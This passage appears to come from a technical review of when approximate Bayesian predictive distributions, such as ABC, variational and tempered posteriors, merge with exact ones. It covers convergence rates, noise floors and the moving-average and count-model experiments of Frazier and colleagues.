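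A smaller mismatch is that Frazier and colleagues state the theorem's conclusion "with $\mathbb P$-probability 1", but they assume consistency in probability and prove only convergence in probability. Convergence in probability means that a large distance is unlikely at any one large $T$, whereas convergence with probability 1 means that along almost every growing data series the distance eventually becomes small and stays small. For example, if a large distance occurred independently with probability $1/T$ at each sample size, its probability would vanish as $T$ grows, yet one would expect about seven occurrences between $T=1{,}000$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$. The weaker result is enough for someone with a single data set of fixed size. Someone who follows a single series as it grows would want the stronger one, and the same proof provides it if both posteriors are consistent with probability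 1.

### Expected scores

Theorem 2 turns merging into a statement about forecast accuracy. For a strictly proper scoring rule $S$, the expected scores of the two predictives under the true distribution become equal:

$$\bigl|\mathbb E_{y\sim F}S(P,y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim F}S(G,y)\bigr|\to0\quad\text{in probability.}$$

The averages of these expected scores over all possible data sets also become equal, because $P$ and $G$ both approach $F$ and therefore both scores approach the score of $F$.

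This holds for bounded scores that vary smoothly with the forecast, such as the continuous ranked probability score on a bounded range. It can fail for the log score. Suppose $P=F$ gives an event probability $1/T$, and $G$ gives it $e^{-T^2}$. As $T$ grows, TV vanishes because it is below $1/T$, but the expected loss from using $G$ is about $T$ and grows without limit. Ordinary models with normal or similar noise don't behave this way, but the theorem as printed covers every strictly proper score, so it needs some restriction on the tails.

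A third part of the theorem states that the differences are zero if and only if the summaries are sufficient and the tolerance is zero. The "if" is right, but the "only if" is too strong. For example, an ABC user might want to forecast the first of two unrelated series, each with its own parameter. Summaries that keep the whole first series and drop the second are not sufficient, but $G$ still equals $P$ for every data set.

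Frazier and colleagues argue heuristically that $P$ should be the better predictive before the two become equal, which the merging result alone does not establish. In large samples both posteriors are approximately normal, provided the ABC tolerance shrinks faster than the sampling error of the summaries. The exact posterior centres on the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, and the ABC posterior on a less precise estimate $\tilde\theta$. To a first approximation, $P$ is the model's forecast at $\hat\theta$ and $G$ is its forecast at $\tilde\theta$. Because $\hat\theta$ varies less around $\theta_0$, $P$ should be closer to $F$ on average and score at least as well.

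In the median example, the exact forecast is better only on average. With 100 observations, the expected loss in log score relative to using $\theta_0$ is 0.0050 for the mean and 0.0079 for the median. But in about 38% of data sets the median lies closer to $\theta_0$ than the mean does, so the approximate forecast is better, ignoring the slight difference in spread.

### Consistency is sufficient but not necessary

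The proof uses consistency only to show that the probability both posteriors give to parameter values whose forecasts are far from $F$ goes to zero. The posteriors need not concentrate on the true values of parameters that do not affect the forecast. In the example of the two series, the ABC posterior for the second parameter stays equal to the prior, and the forecast of the first series is no less accurate as a result. Similarly, if each observation has mean $\theta_1+\theta_2$, the data determine only the sum, so neither posterior is consistent for the pair. This does not affect the forecast, which depends only on the sum.

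The predictives can merge even when the posteriors do not. In empirical Bayes, for example, the forecaster chooses the settings of the prior from the data. Suppose the prior in the running example is $N(0,\tau)$, the true mean is 0, and the forecaster chooses the $\tau$ that makes the observed data most probable. In 68% of data sets that choice is $\tau=0$, and the posterior then puts all its probability on $\theta=0$. Its TV from the posterior under any fixed positive $\tau$ is 1 at every sample size. The predictives still merge because both posteriors concentrate at zero. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026) make the general point in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* that consistency of both posteriors makes the predictives merge, even in degenerate cases like this one.

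Two predictives can agree on a single outcome even if the posteriors are not concentrated. If the outcome is yes or no and $\theta$ is the probability of yes, the forecast depends only on the posterior mean of $\theta$. A posterior with all its mass at $\theta=0.5$ and one with its mass split evenly between 0 and 1 therefore give the same forecast for the next outcome, but different joint forecasts for the next two.

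### Other approximations that merge

In regular models, the empirical Bayes predictive merges with the predictive from every fixed setting of the prior, so we cannot tell from merging alone which of them it approximates. Rizzelli and colleagues therefore compare the sizes of the gaps. For a typical fixed setting, the gap between the empirical Bayes posterior and the fixed-setting posterior is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the gap between the corresponding predictives is of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Both gaps are of smaller order for the "oracle" setting, which gives the true parameter value the highest prior density.

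In the running example, the mean has a $N(\lambda,1)$ prior. Empirical Bayes sets $\lambda$ to the sample average, and the oracle setting is $\lambda=\theta_0$. If $\theta_0=0$ and 100 observations average 0.09, the TV between the empirical Bayes predictive and the predictive with $\lambda=2$ is 0.007. The TV between the empirical Bayes and oracle predictives is 0.0003.

McLatchie and colleagues study tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power $\tau$ before combining it with the prior:

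$$q_\tau(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^\tau .$$

A power below 1 makes the data count for less, and many statisticians use it to protect against a wrong model. The over-dispersed posterior in the running example is a tempered posterior with $\tau=0.185$. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, for all powers within fixed positive limits, the predictive approaches the plug-in forecast, the model's forecast at the maximum-likelihood estimate, as the sample grows. These predictives, including the ordinary one at $\tau=1$, therefore approach one another. In the running example, with $\tau$ fixed at 0.185, increasing the sample from nine observations to 900 reduces the TV distance to the exact predictive from 0.088 to 0.001.

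Their normal example uses observations from $N(0,1)$ and powers from 0.01 to 100. They generated 1,000 data sets at each sample size and computed the TV between each tempered predictive and the true distribution. The TV was nearly constant over a wide range of powers, so there was no best power. They warn against concluding that the plug-in forecast is a safe default. For yes-or-no data with a success probability of 0.6, five observations are all failures about 1% of the time, and the plug-in forecast then gives success a probability of zero. In a similar experiment, the power still mattered for some data sets of 100 observations.

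The two predictives can still converge if the power shrinks as the sample grows, but only if it shrinks slowly. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove that the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate if the power goes to zero more slowly than $1/n$, and that this can fail at $1/n$. This limit matters in practice because the power chosen by Bayesian cross-validation shrank at roughly that rate when they simulated a regression that omitted a relevant variable. In the running example, a power of $1.67/T$ keeps the posterior variance at 0.54 for every sample size, so TV from the exact predictive rises from 0.088 at nine observations towards 0.113.

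Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2021) give a merging result for variational approximations in *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction*. They replace the log likelihood with the sum of the scores of the model's one-step forecasts on the data, under a scoring rule the user chooses. This gives what they call a Gibbs posterior, which favours parameter values that forecast well by that rule. Sampling from it often takes too much computation when the model has many parameters, so they approximate it variationally. They prove that the approximate predictive merges in TV with the exact predictive, which here is the Gibbs predictive rather than the ordinary Bayesian one. The merging holds in probability, for data that may be dependent over time and heavy-tailed. In a model small enough for MCMC, the approximate and exact predictives also had nearly identical accuracy on new data, whether or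 not the model was correct.

### Wrong models

Neither the tempering result nor the loss-based one assumes a correct model. The proof of Theorem 1 does, because it uses the true forecast $F$ as an intermediate step. But the two predictives still merge if both posteriors concentrate at the same value $\theta^\star$, since the forecast at $\theta^\star$ can then replace $F$ in the proof. Tempering does not change $\theta^\star$, because raising a likelihood to a power does not move its maximum. Similarly, a variational approximation to a Gibbs posterior concentrates at the parameter value with the best expected score.

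When the model is wrong, the exact and ABC predictives need not converge to each other. The exact posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, while the ABC posterior concentrates where the model best reproduces the summaries. Suppose the forecaster assumes $N(\theta,0.9)$ but the observations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The exact posterior settles on the true mean, 1, while an ABC posterior based on the median settles on the true median, 0.693. TV between the two predictives therefore converges to 0.128 rather than 0. If the ABC user had chosen the mean as the summary, both posteriors would have settled on 1 and the predictives would have merged, even though the model would still be wrong.

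Such a persistent gap does not show that $G$ is the worse forecast. The exact predictive does better on the log score, because the distribution it converges to is by definition the best the model can do on that score. But for a user who needs a single number and wants to minimise absolute error, the centre of the ABC forecast is better, with an average error of 0.693 against 0.736 for the exact predictive.

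Theorem 1 also assumes that $P$ and $G$ use the same conditional forecast for each $\theta$, an assumption that fails if the forecaster approximates hidden states as well.

### Approximations repeated as data arrive

So far each approximate posterior has come from the full data set. Some systems don't have time for that. A digital twin, a virtual copy of a machine that engineers keep in step with the real one, has to update within moments of each measurement. *Sequential Bayesian parameter–state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) develops a variational method for such uses. It builds each new approximation from the previous one and the latest measurement, without returning to older data, so any error in one step becomes part of the prior for the next.

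Their companion paper, *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (2025), examines how these errors combine. Let $p_k$ be the exact posterior after $k$ observations and $q_k$ the approximate one, and let $q_k^*$ be the result of updating $q_{k-1}$ exactly. For TV they prove

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_k,q_k)\le K_k\,\mathrm{TV}(p_{k-1},q_{k-1})+\mathrm{TV}(q_k^*,q_k).$$

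The last term is the fresh error at step $k$. The factor $K_k$ is the highest likelihood that any parameter value gives the new observation, divided by the average likelihood under the previous posterior. A maximum is never below an average, so $K_k$ is at least 1 and the bound on past errors never shrinks. In the running example, this bound typically grows by about 65% per observation once the posterior is narrow. After about 14 more observations, the bound on an error of 0.001 therefore exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative because TV is at most 1.

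The actual errors can behave much better. In one numerical check, Wang and Gorodetsky start from the priors $N(-10,5)$ and $N(8,5)$, whose TV is practically 1, and update both exactly with the same observation 20 times. The final TV is 0.47. They also give conditions under which an update reduces an existing error. Roughly, the two distributions should be similar where the new observation has high likelihood and differ mainly where it has low likelihood, so that the update shrinks the part where they disagree.

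Even errors that never build up can prevent merging. If each update in the running example leaves the posterior variance 2% too large, the TV between the exact and the approximate update is only 0.005. But the extra variance discounts old observations by 2% at every step, so the posterior variance stops falling at 0.018, the value that 50 observations would give. The posterior's centre keeps fluctuating around $\theta_0$, and the TV from the exact predictive stays around 0.03 however long the series is.

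Making each variance 2% too small instead of 2% too large is arguably worse. The posterior narrows too quickly and gives later observations less and less weight. Its variance goes to zero while its centre settles at a value that is typically off by about 0.1. The average TV from the exact predictive is again about 0.03, but the approximate posterior now rules out the true value.

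## How fast the distances shrink and how to read the curve

The merging theorem gives conditions under which the total variation distance (TV) goes to zero as the sample size $T$ grows, but not how fast. In regular models, a short calculation gives the rate, which can be compared with a curve of distances computed at several sample sizes.

### The rates in a regular model

Suppose both posteriors narrow around the true parameter value, and their centres differ by a random amount $\Delta$ whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Each predictive is then approximately the model's forecast at the centre of its posterior. An expansion by Frazier and colleagues shows that the posterior's spread adds only a term of order $1/T$, because parameter values just above and just below the centre have nearly opposite effects on the forecast. In large samples, the gap between $P$ and $G$ therefore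 comes mostly from $\Delta$.

Now let both predictives be normal with variance 1 and means $\Delta$ apart. Their CDFs differ at $x$ by about $|\Delta|\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For a pure shift, TV is the largest of these gaps, and the integrated squared CDF difference $D$ adds up their squares:

$$\mathrm{TV}\approx\phi(0)\,|\Delta|=0.399\,|\Delta|,\qquad D\approx\Delta^2\int\phi(x)^2dx=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt\pi}=0.282\,\Delta^2 .$$

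The Fisher information rule gives a Hellinger distance of $H\approx|\Delta|/\sqrt8=0.354\,|\Delta|$. The squared overlap is $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2\approx1-0.798\,|\Delta|$. At $\Delta=0.2$, the formulas for TV, $D$ and $H$ are still within 1% of the exact values.

Quadrupling $T$ halves the typical $\Delta$. This halves TV, $H$ and the gap between the squared overlap and 1, but it quarters $D$. On logarithmic axes the curves are straight lines, with slope −1 for $D$ and −1/2 for the other three. Taking the square root of $D$, or computing an RMSE on a fixed grid, gives a slope of −1/2.

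*Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes a result of Devroye and colleagues that confirms the spread plays a minor role. The TV between $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ and $N(0,1)$ is at most $|\mu|/2+3|\sigma^2-1|/2$, and it is at least $|\mu|/5$ when $|\mu|$ is below 1/40. If $\mu$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and the variance gap like $1/T$, TV must also shrink like $1/\sqrt T$.

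### Forecasting from the mean and from the median

The observations are now normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and known variance 1 instead of 0.9, and the prior is very wide. The exact posterior is $N(\bar y,1/T)$, which depends on the data only through the sample mean $\bar y$. The approximate forecaster has only the sample median $M$. This can happen in practice because statistical offices such as Eurostat often release only robust summaries to protect privacy, according to *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* (2023).

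No simulation is necessary here, because the posterior given the median has a formula. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) takes it from a 1990 paper by Doksum and Lo. For odd $T$ and a prior density $\pi(\theta)$ it is

$$p(\theta\mid M)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\phi(M-\theta)\,\bigl[\Phi(M-\theta)\,(1-\Phi(M-\theta))\bigr]^{(T-1)/2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. One observation lies at $M$, half of the others lie below it and half above. In large samples this posterior is close to $N(M,\pi/(2T))$, where $\pi$ is now the number 3.14. For normal data the median is 63.7% as efficient as the mean, as *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) notes, so the median of 1,000 observations is about as precise as the mean of 637.

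The gap between the centres is $\Delta=M-\bar y$. Lévy (2008), in *Use of the median in physics and astronomy*, derives the joint large-sample distribution of the two statistics. For normal data with variance 1, the mean has variance $1/T$, the median has variance $\pi/(2T)$, and their covariance is $1/T$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(M-\bar y)=\frac{\pi}{2T}+\frac1T-\frac2T=\frac{\pi/2-1}{T}\approx\frac{0.571}{T}.$$

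The standard deviation of $\Delta$ is $0.756/\sqrt T$ and the mean of $|\Delta|$ is $0.603/\sqrt T$. Multiplying by the constants above gives a mean TV of about $0.24/\sqrt T$, a mean $H$ of about $0.21/\sqrt T$ and a mean $D$ of about $0.16/T$.

For comparison, the last column of the table below shows an approximation that adds 0.2 to the median at every sample size.

| $T$ | Mean TV | Mean $H$ | Mean squared overlap | Mean $D$ | Mean TV, centre 0.2 off |
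|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.953 | 0.0016 | 0.079 |
| 400 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.976 | 0.00040 | 0.080 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.988 | 0.00010 | 0.080 |
| 6,400 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.000025 | 0.080 |

With the constant error, TV levels out at 0.080 and $D$ at 0.0113, the values for the shifted predictive in the running example.

The extra variance of the posterior based on the median barely affects the forecast. It raises the variance of the next observation by $0.57/T$, which on its own would give a TV of about $0.14/T$, or 0.0014 at $T=100$.

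### When other slopes are right

A slope other than −1/2 is not necessarily a mistake. If the centres agree to within order $1/T$, as happens with different priors, TV falls with slope −1 and $D$ with slope −2. The formula of Rizzelli and colleagues implies that the centres differ by the gap between the slopes of the two log prior densities at the true value, divided by $T$ times the Fisher information. For the priors $N(0,0.9)$ and $N(2,0.9)$ with noise variance 0.9, that difference is $2/T$, so TV in the earlier example with these priors fell about tenfold each time the sample grew about tenfold. Tempering with a very wide prior also gives a slope of −1, because it changes the posterior's spread but not its centre.

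The distance between two posteriors can shrink at a different rate from the distance between their forecasts. *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) studies two normal approximations to a posterior. The Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior's peak, and Gaussian variational inference uses the normal distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. For both, the TV from the exact posterior generally falls like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, but the error in the posterior mean falls like $1/n$ for Laplace and $1/n^2$ for the variational method. In an experiment averaging over ten posteriors at each $n$, the fitted slopes for the error in the mean were −1.04 and −2.02. Since a forecast depends mostly on the posterior's centre, the TV between the exact and approximate predictives would presumably also have slopes near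 −1 and −2.

In approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), the tolerance can also make the slope flatter than −1/2. Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016) work out how fast the ABC posterior concentrates, and what shape it approaches, depending on how fast the tolerance shrinks, in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*. In the median example, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2/3$ to the variance of $\theta$, which alone gives a TV of about $0.08\,\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, this contribution falls like $1/\sqrt T$ and the slope stays at −1/2. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, the contribution eventually dominates and the slope is −1/4.

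*Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (2023) finds that the posterior concentrates more slowly as the number of slowly converging summaries grows, and that adding fast-converging ones does not change the rate. The effect on the forecast depends on whether the slow summaries shift the posterior's centre or only widen the posterior. A well-centred posterior of width $T^{-1/4}$ adds only $T^{-1/2}$ to the predictive variance.

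TV and $H$ have different slopes in models whose densities have moving endpoints. For shifted uniform densities, where $H=\sqrt{\mathrm{TV}}$, a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ between the centres gives slopes of −1/2 for TV and −1/4 for $H$.

### Drawing the curve

1. Choose at least four sample sizes, each the same multiple of the one before, such as 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400.
2. Simulate many independent data sets of each size from the model, and compute $P$, $G$ and the distances for each data set.
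3. Average each distance over the data sets. For the squared overlap, use 1 minus the average.
4. Plot the averages against $T$ on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line.
5. Compare the slope with the theoretical one, which in the regular case is −1/2 for TV, $H$ and the overlap shortfall and −1 for $D$.
6. Check whether the curve flattens at the largest sample sizes. If it does, repeat the calculation with more draws $m$.

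Averaging over data sets is essential because $\Delta$ varies so much between them. In the median example with $T=100$, the middle 90% of data sets have TVs between 0.002 and 0.059. A data set of 400 observations has a larger TV than an independent one of 100 about 30% of the time, so the distance can easily appear to grow when only one data set of each size is compared.

With 100 data sets at each size, the standard error is about 7.6% of its value for the mean TV and about 14% for the mean $D$. A TV slope computed from just two sizes, $T$ and $4T$, then has a standard error of 0.08, which is too large to distinguish −1/2 from −0.4. Using all four sizes in the table gives slope standard errors of 0.024 for TV and 0.046 for $D$. Each is about 5% of the corresponding slope, so either distance can distinguish a regular decline from a flat curve.

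Multiplying the distance by $\sqrt n$ makes departures from the expected $1/\sqrt n$ rate easier to see, because the curve stays flat if the rate holds. McLatchie and colleagues plot $\sqrt n$ times TV, with a thin line for each data set, a thick line for the average and dotted lines for the 5% and 95% quantiles. In the median example, $\sqrt T$ times the mean TV stays at 0.24, but it rises from 0.8 at $T=100$ to 6.4 at $T=6{,}400$ when the centre is off by 0.2.

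A forecaster with one long real series can use subsamples of it instead of simulated data. In *Resampling simplicial depth*, Nagy, Wendler and Jentsch (2026) use subsamples to estimate a convergence rate for a measure of how central a point is in a data cloud. They take the typical error at two subsample sizes and divide the log ratio of the errors by the log ratio of the sizes. In their problem, the only theoretically possible exponents are 1/2 and 1, so they can round the estimate to one of these, with a cut-off at 3/4.

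Their raw estimate is too high on average, because they measure errors from the full-sample value and a larger subsample shares more data with the full sample. With 1,000 observations and subsamples of 100 and 400, a true exponent of 1/2 would be estimated as about 0.65. They correct this by replacing a subsample size $a$ with $an/(n-a)$, where $n$ is the full sample size. Comparing $P$ with $G$ on the same subsample avoids the problem, because it doesn't use the full-sample value. But subsamples of 400 from 1,000 observations overlap heavily, so averaging over them removes much less noise than averaging over independent data sets.

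### Plateau or noise floor

A curve can flatten because the distance has a positive limit or because the curve has reached the noise floor of the simulation. Suppose the forecaster in the median example knows $P$ exactly but estimates $G$ with the empirical CDF of $m$ simulated outcomes. The noise floor for $D$ is about $0.564/m$, or 0.0011 for 500 draws. The true $D$ of $0.16/T$ falls below that at about $T = 140$, after which the noise hides most of the decline.

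| $T$ | Median, $m=500$ | Median, $m=50{,}000$ | 0.2 off, $m=500$ | 0.2 off, $m=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0016 | 0.0139 | 0.0128 |
| 400 | 0.0015 | 0.00041 | 0.0128 | 0.0117 |
| 1,600 | 0.0012 | 0.00011 | 0.0125 | 0.0114 |
| 6,400 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0124 | 0.0113 |

With 500 draws, both curves flatten. Raising $m$ to 50,000 lowers the last value for the median by a factor of about 30, but it lowers the last value for the approximation with the constant error by only 9%. Increasing $m$ therefore helps distinguish a noise floor, which drops, from a real plateau, which stays where it is.

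The mixture of parameters largely avoids the problem here, because its noise comes only from the draws of $\theta$, which lie closer together as the posterior narrows. The floor for $D$ is about $0.44/(Tm)$, so it falls with $T$ at the same rate as the true distance. With $m=500$, the floor is about half a percent of the true distance at every $T$. If the true $D$ falls like $1/T^2$, as it does for two different priors, $m$ still has to grow in proportion to $T$ to keep the floor at the same fraction of $D$.

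ABC can also produce a real plateau, unrelated to the summaries, if the user keeps a fixed share of the simulations, because the tolerance then stops shrinking as $T$ grows. Frazier and colleagues point out that the share has to fall like $T^{-k/2}$ for a model with $k$ parameters. With three parameters, quadrupling $T$ cuts the share to an eighth, so keeping the same number of draws takes eight times as many simulated data sets, each four times as long. Accepting a smaller share removes this plateau, but drawing more outcomes from the accepted parameter values does not.

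### Limits of a finite curve

A decline over a few sample sizes does not prove that the limit is zero. Suppose the approximation in the median example adds a constant error of 0.01 instead of 0.2. Between $T=100$ and $T=1{,}600$ the mean TV falls from 0.024 to 0.007, a slope of −0.46. With 100 data sets per size, this is hardly distinguishable from −1/2, yet TV eventually levels out at 0.004. A constant error $b$ becomes visible only once the random gap between the centres has shrunk to a comparable size, which happens at a $T$ of about $0.57/b^2$, or 14 for an error of 0.2 and 5,700 for an error of 0.01. A curve that ends at $T_{\max}$ can therefore at best rule out constant errors much larger than $0.76/\sqrt{T_{\max}}$.

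Flattening also doesn't prove that the limit is positive. A distance equal to $1/\ln T$ goes to zero, but it falls only from 0.217 to 0.114 between $T=100$ and $T=6{,}400$, and its curve keeps getting flatter. Fitting a straight line assumes that the distance behaves like a power of $T$. *Asymptotically Exact Inference in Conditional Moment Inequality Models* (2011) makes the same assumption when it estimates a rate from subsamples, and describes cases in which the rate could oscillate instead.

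A small distance at a single $T$ is even weaker evidence, because $P$ and $G$ may be close for reasons other than convergence. If both forecasters in the median example have the same narrow prior, $N(0,0.01)$, and the true mean is 0, the mean TV is about 0.006 at $T=10$, 0.010 at $T=100$ and 0.007 at $T=1{,}000$. The forecasts agree at ten observations because both still depend heavily on the shared prior, and the distance grows before it shrinks. Frazier and colleagues likewise obtained a very accurate predictive distribution at 500 observations from summaries that did not meet their conditions for consistency.

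The procedure also requires the exact predictive for every data set at every $T$. Four sample sizes with 100 data sets each take 400 exact runs, and if running time is proportional to $T$, the largest size in the table accounts for three quarters of the total time. The procedure can't be used for a model with no usable likelihood, because the exact predictive is unavailable.

When the likelihood is available but exact sampling takes too long, error bounds can partly replace it. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) gives bounds on the TV between the Laplace approximation and the exact posterior, and one can compute them for the data at hand. Predictives are never further apart in TV than the posteriors behind them, so the same bounds also apply to the predictives. But these bounds typically fall like $1/\sqrt n$, even where the predictives approach each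 other like $1/n$, so one can't infer the slope of the forecast error from the slope of the bound.

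## Experiments that compare approximate with exact predictives

Frazier and colleagues tested the merging theorem on a second-order moving average model, in which each observation combines the latest random shock with the two before it:

$$y_t=e_t+\theta_1e_{t-1}+\theta_2e_{t-2}.$$

They simulated data with $\theta_1=0.8$, $\theta_2=0.6$ and normal shocks of variance $\sigma^2=1$, and treated all three parameters as unknown. The prior was uniform, with $\sigma^2$ between 0 and 3 and both coefficients between 0 and just under 1. This model has a usable likelihood, so they could compute $P$ by MCMC and compare it with a $G$ from approximate Bayesian computation (ABC).

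### The merging experiment

The ABC summaries were sample autocovariances. The autocovariance $\gamma_k$ is the average product of two observations $k$ steps apart, so $\gamma_0$ is the variance. The smallest of the four sets of summaries contained $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$, and each larger set added the next autocovariance, up to $\gamma_4$. For each sample size (500, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000), Frazier and colleagues averaged the four measures over 100 simulated data sets.

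With the three larger sets, the RMSE between the CDFs, the total variation distance (TV) and the Hellinger distance fell at every step, and the squared overlap rose. With the smallest set, none of the measures improved steadily. The theorem predicts improvement only for sets whose ABC posterior is consistent, which is the case for all but the smallest.

The results appear only as plots, so the direction of the curves can be read more reliably than their slopes. The last step, from 4,000 to 5,000 observations, is weak evidence of a decline because TV should fall by only about 11%, while the standard error of each average is at least 8% of its value. If the data sets at the two sizes were independent, each curve had about a one in six chance of rising over this step. The step from 500 to 2,000, where TV should halve, is much stronger evidence.

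### Why two autocovariances are not enough

In this model the autocovariances converge to

$$\gamma_0=\sigma^2(1+\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2),\qquad \gamma_1=\sigma^2\theta_1(1+\theta_2),\qquad \gamma_2=\sigma^2\theta_2 .$$

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so a curve of other values that the prior allows gives the same $\gamma_0=2$ and $\gamma_1=1.28$ as the true values. For each set of values, the last column below gives the standard deviation of the gap between the centre of its forecast and the centre of the true forecast.

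| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\gamma_0$ | $\gamma_1$ | $\gamma_2$ | Typical gap between forecast centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.903 | 0.4 | 1.012 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.405 | 0.40 |
| 0.821 | 0.5 | 1.040 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.520 | 0.16 |
| 0.800 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.825 | 0.8 | 0.862 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.689 | 0.36 |

However many observations there are, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ cannot separate these rows, and the ABC posterior stays spread along the curve. Adding $\gamma_2$ separates them. (The appendix by Frazier and colleagues leaves out the factor $\sigma^2$ in the limits of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Three autocovariances are still enough, because the prior allows only invertible models, and the autocovariances of an invertible moving average determine its parameters.)

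Yet at $T=500$ the forecast from the smallest set was close to the exact one, seemingly for two reasons. First, the curve is short and the truth lies well inside it. Values of $\theta_2$ that are too low and values that are too high shift the forecast in mostly opposite directions, and with a uniform prior the average $\theta_2$ along the curve is about 0.6, the true value. Averaging over the posterior therefore cancels much of the error. By a rough calculation, the remaining TV is 0.05 or 0.06, even with unlimited data.

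Second, the other sets perform poorly at this sample size, because autocovariances are poor estimators in a moving average model. In large samples, an estimate of $\theta_2$ from $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ has a standard error of about $4.6/\sqrt T$, compared with $0.8/\sqrt T$ for maximum likelihood. At $T=500$ that is 0.21 against 0.04, which also explains why the ABC posteriors looked so different from the exact ones. The resulting TV between the predictives averages roughly $1.5/\sqrt T$, or 0.07 at 500 observations and 0.02 at 5,000. The smallest set therefore has no visible disadvantage at first and falls behind only because the other sets improve.

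### Five hundred draws at every sample size

To make the ABC posterior consistent, Frazier and colleagues kept a share of $50\,T^{-3/2}$ of the simulated parameter values. They simulated $10\,T^{3/2}$ values, which left 500 ABC draws at every $T$. The exact method used 20,000 MCMC draws throughout, after discarding 5,000 to let the chain settle.

The noise floor with 500 draws depends on how one turns them into a predictive, and Frazier and colleagues describe two ways. One is the mixture of parameters, which they used for a model of count data. It would be natural here too, because the forecast for given parameters is normal. The simulation error in the centre of $G$ would then be about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 4.5%, of the typical distance between the centres of $P$ and $G$. Both the error and the distance shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, so the noise floor would stay well below the distance at every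 sample size.

The other way is to simulate one outcome from each draw. The floor for the integrated squared CDF difference $D$ would then be 0.0011 at every $T$, compared with a true average of about 0.019 at 500 observations and 0.0019 at 5,000. The measured value would therefore fall by a factor of about 7 instead of 10. The effect on TV would be larger. With a kernel density estimate, its floor would be around 0.04, so the measured average would fall only from about 0.08 to 0.045. Every curve for the larger sets could still decline, as it does in the plots, but much of its final height would be simulation error.

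Neither way of estimating $G$ can explain the difference between the sets of summaries, since all four used the same number of draws.

### Forecast scores and computing time

Before the merging experiment, Frazier and colleagues compared forecasts from the same model on 500 simulated outcomes. They started with 500 observations and added each outcome to the data before forecasting the next. Higher values are better in every row.

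| Average score | Up to $\gamma_1$ | Up to $\gamma_2$ | Up to $\gamma_3$ | Up to $\gamma_4$ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −1.43 | −1.42 | −1.43 | −1.43 | −1.40 |
| Quadratic score | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| CRPS (sign reversed) | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

The inconsistent set did as well as two of the three consistent ones. All four scored 0.02 or 0.03 lower in log score than the exact predictive. The shifted and over-dispersed forecasts in the running example, which have TVs of 0.08 and 0.09, lose about as much. A loss of this size is also to be expected from the poor precision of the autocovariances. For the set that goes up to $\gamma_2$, the large-sample loss is about $17/T$, which averages 0.024 as the sample grows from 500 to 1,000. Frazier and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for most uses, but the predictives are "nearly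 identical" only in the sense that the running example's forecasts are.

Their other example is the count model with survival probability $\rho$ and an average of $\lambda$ new units per period. The true values were $\rho=0.4$ and $\lambda=2$, and the first forecast used 100 observations. ABC kept the closest 200 of 20,000 simulated parameter values. The ABC posteriors for both parameters differed greatly from the exact ones, and the one for $\lambda$ was far more spread out over the prior's range of 0 to 10. But the ABC and exact predictives nearly coincided. Over 100 forecasts, both had an average log score of −1.89 and an average quadratic score of 0.17.

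Part of the reason is probably that errors in the two parameters offset each other. The long-run mean of the counts is $\mu=\lambda/(1-\rho)$, and the expected next count is

$$\rho\,y_T+\lambda=\mu+\rho\,(y_T-\mu).$$

Suppose the data fix $\mu$ at 3.33 but leave $\rho$ uncertain. Halving $\rho$ to 0.2 then requires raising $\lambda$ to 2.67 to keep $\mu$ the same. If the last count was 3, this changes the expected next count only from 3.20 to 3.27, and the TV between the two forecasts is 0.035, although the parameters are far apart. The forecasts would differ more after an unusually high or low count.

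The exact calculation for the counts took just under four and a half minutes, about 18 times as long as ABC. It integrated numerically over a grid of parameter values, so a coarser grid would have reduced the difference. For the moving average model at $T=500$, the exact method took just over six minutes, about 115 times as long as ABC, but ABC's speed advantage shrank quickly as the sample grew.

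| $T$ | Share of draws kept | Simulated data sets | Exact time divided by ABC time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45% | 112,000 | 115 |
| 2,000 | 0.056% | 894,000 | 21 |
| 4,000 | 0.020% | 2.5 million | 9 |
| 5,000 | 0.014% | 3.5 million | almost 5 |

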